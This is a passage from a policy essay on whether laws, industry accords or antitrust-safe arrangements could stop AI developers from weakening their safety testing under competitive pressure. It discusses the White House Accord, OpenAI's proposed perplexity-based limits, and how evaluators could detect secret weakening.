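Still, disclosure supplies much of what a ban would need. Each published version gives a dated baseline, and the developer has to put its reason for changing it on record. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so inventing a reason would be legally risky. A legislature could turn these rules into a ban on competitive weakening by adding that a rival's conduct is not an acceptable justification. Judging by *Mangold*, that would probably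 affect developers' stated reasons more than their conduct.

### What the White House Accord contains and omits

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the most prominent agreement among American developers. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its text. Each company promises four layers of control:

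- It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems.
- It will give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work.
- It will have an independent auditor or evaluator check them as well.
- It will make an independent committee of its board responsible for seeing that the company fixes any problems.

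The companies also agree to meet regularly to set safety standards and accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

The Accord sets no penalties, does not limit speed, and does not require companies to publish the audit results, as Gan points out. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or single testing method. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

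The most important omission for a non-regression rule is a baseline. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company sets the intended standard. If Alder had signed and then cut its tests to four weeks, the auditor could truthfully report that the four-week tests were operating as intended.

The regular meetings could fill this gap if the companies used them to agree on what the controls must contain. The signatories and the government seem to expect different things from the Accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

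A second agreement followed in November, with different members. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that a declaration was signed in Paris by six governments, including Canada's and France's, and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The signatories also agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. It is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

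### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

OpenAI has proposed another kind of agreement, which would limit how far developers advance their AI rather than stop them from weakening their safeguards. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers commit not to cross a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. On 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a series of limits that could change as safeguards improved. Developers would show that their safeguards were sufficient before going further.

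*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, that the pause had hurt it competitively, and that common standards would let developers be cautious without losing ground. This is the usual argument for a non-regression treaty, but applied to limits on progress instead of a ban on weakening standards. If all developers had to stop at the same limit, Alder could not get past it sooner by shortening its tests. Below the limit, though, Alder could still halve its tests to beat Birch to market.

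The limit would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, and a better model would score lower on both. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

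Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models' scores hard to compare. Suppose two models both give a word a 25% chance. The first treats the word as a single token and has a loss of 1.39. The second splits it in two and gives each half a 50% chance, for a loss of 0.69 per token. The models predict the word equally well, but the second has half the loss per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character would solve this if the companies also tested on the same text.

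Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises a more basic objection. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) supports shared measures for pacing but notes that loss covers only the first stage of training. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so a developer that had reached a limit on loss could keep improving its models that way. OpenAI's own figures support the objection. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart, so a limit on loss alone would have captured hardly any of the progress between them.

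OpenAI has also not settled which institutions would oversee the limits it proposes. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* notes that Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the later post leaves open how to enforce the limits and what governments would do.

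A non-regression clause avoids many of these problems because it compares each party with its own past, so the parties don't have to agree on a common scale. But OpenAI's approach, unlike such a clause, could bind newcomers that have no safeguards to weaken and require better safeguards as models become more capable.

### Writing the rule into law

A statute could bind developers that would never sign an agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition "very real", though he thinks companies can partly counteract it by setting a good example. He outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier in general. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the government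 could block models it considered unsafe, and that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

Such a law would set minimum rules, which do not need a link to competition. A developer that failed to meet one would be in breach whatever its reasons, and no rival would have to prove a loss. But if the legal minimum were three weeks of testing, Alder could still cut its testing from eight weeks to four. To prevent that, the legislature would have to protect voluntary safeguards above the minimum, which would give developers a reason to promise no more than the law required. Tizzano's worry about standstill clauses applies more strongly to developers because, unlike parliaments, they have no voters who may ask them for stricter rules.

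### Competition law

An agreement among developers could be illegal. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts assess them in two ways. Price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output are illegal per se, so courts do not consider their actual effects on the market. For most other agreements, courts apply the rule of reason and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. A court could see a promise by rivals to slow development together as a restriction on output. If it ruled the promise illegal per se, a safety argument would be unlikely to change the outcome.

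The Supreme Court has rejected an argument much like the one for a competitive-weakening ban. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which Holland & Knight cites, a society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Court held that the society could not defend the rule by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

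The wording of a ban could therefore create a legal risk for companies that it does not create for governments. A trade clause needs a link to competition to leave room for domestic policy. Among companies, the same link could be damaging evidence in an antitrust case, because rivals would be agreeing in writing not to change their products in ways that helped them compete. An agreement on test methods that left each company free to choose its own release dates would be easier to defend. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes an agreement to slow down together from one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timeline. Competitors who enforced a ban by jointly cutting off a violator might also face a claim over the boycott.

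Existing antitrust exemptions help only in part. Gan notes that qualifying joint ventures and standards work are judged under the rule of reason under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, but Holland & Knight considers this protection incomplete. The firm quotes Amodei's suggestion of "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also proposes legislation and regulatory guidance. A statute that imposed the duty directly would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since each developer would be obeying the law, not a deal with its rivals. A promise that a company made independently would also largely avoid it.

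Some critics suspect that established companies want protection from competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would create a cartel because newcomers could not afford to comply with the rules. This concern is fair for expensive minimum standards but weaker for a non-regression rule, which costs almost nothing for newcomers, who have no earlier safeguards to keep. An established developer that already tests for eight weeks would have more reason to complain, because it would have to keep doing so while a newcomer tested for one.

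### Developers outside the agreement

Any agreement will leave some developers out. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. No Chinese developer signed it either.

Trade agreements have the same gap. Mexico's promises under the USMCA do not bind countries outside the agreement that compete for the same factories. Mexico accepts this because membership gives it access to the American market on terms outsiders do not get. Developers would need a comparable benefit, and government contracts are the most obvious one. Suppose that keeping its eight weeks costs Alder $100 million a year in business lost to a faster outsider. If only members can win public contracts, and Alder earns $150 million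 a year from them, it is better off staying. If it earns only $50 million, it has a reason to leave.

An outsider might still release something so capable that members could not keep up while following the agreement. A ban could let Alder apply to a regulator for a temporary exemption, whereas OpenAI's competitor clause leaves the decision to OpenAI. Alder would have to prove what the outsider had done and that its own change would not add much to the danger. This process would be slower, partly by design, but a regulator that feared losing a national lead might grant every request.

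### Weakening in secret

Alder announced its cut, but it could instead have kept the eight weeks in its framework and assigned half as many people to the tests, which outsiders might not have noticed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar point about Anthropic's decision to delay training by six weeks, since nobody outside the company had seen the original date or will see the training begin. The blog accepts that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Lawmakers could use that kind of liability by requiring developers to describe their safeguards in documents that investors rely on.

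Evaluators inside the company would be more useful. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. An evaluator with that access to Alder would probably notice that the testing team had shrunk. The evaluator's independence would also matter. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation, and a firm that earns so much from one client may be reluctant to report that client.

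Gan notes that even when all developers comply with a common rule, a secret advance still improves a developer's chances of winning. Putting the burden of proof on developers could offset some of the temptation to advance in secret. A developer that could not produce records of its tests could be presumed to have weakened the tests, much as an effect on trade is presumed under the USMCA. Alder would then have a reason to keep good records and let evaluators see them.

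### Honest corrections

Some safeguards should be dropped. Suppose Alder spends three of its eight weeks on a test whose results turn out to have no relation to how models behave after release. Dropping the test would not harm the public, and it would free staff for more useful work. But if Birch had launched a model the week before, Alder's critics would suspect the motive. A strict ban would make Alder keep the useless test, while a stated-reason rule would let it drop useful tests too, as long as it recorded a reason other than competition.

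An exception could depend on evidence that the new tests protect as well as the old ones, instead of on the developer's motive. Before the change, an independent evaluator could run both sets of tests on 20 models with deliberately planted flaws. If the old tests find 18 flaws and the new ones also find 18, Alder may go ahead. If the new ones find only 12, it may not, even if no rival has released anything for a year. With so few models, a difference of one or two flaws would mean little. The method also covers only flaws that somebody has thought to plant, so it might make a useful test for unexpected behaviour look useless.

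The evidence will often be unclear. Developers usually know more about their tests than a regulator does, which is a reason to defer to them, but they also profit from shorter tests. A waiting period would be a reasonable compromise. Alder could tighten its framework immediately but would have to announce any loosening 60 days before it took effect. This would give evaluators time to object and prevent Alder from using the change to respond to a competitor's launch the week before.
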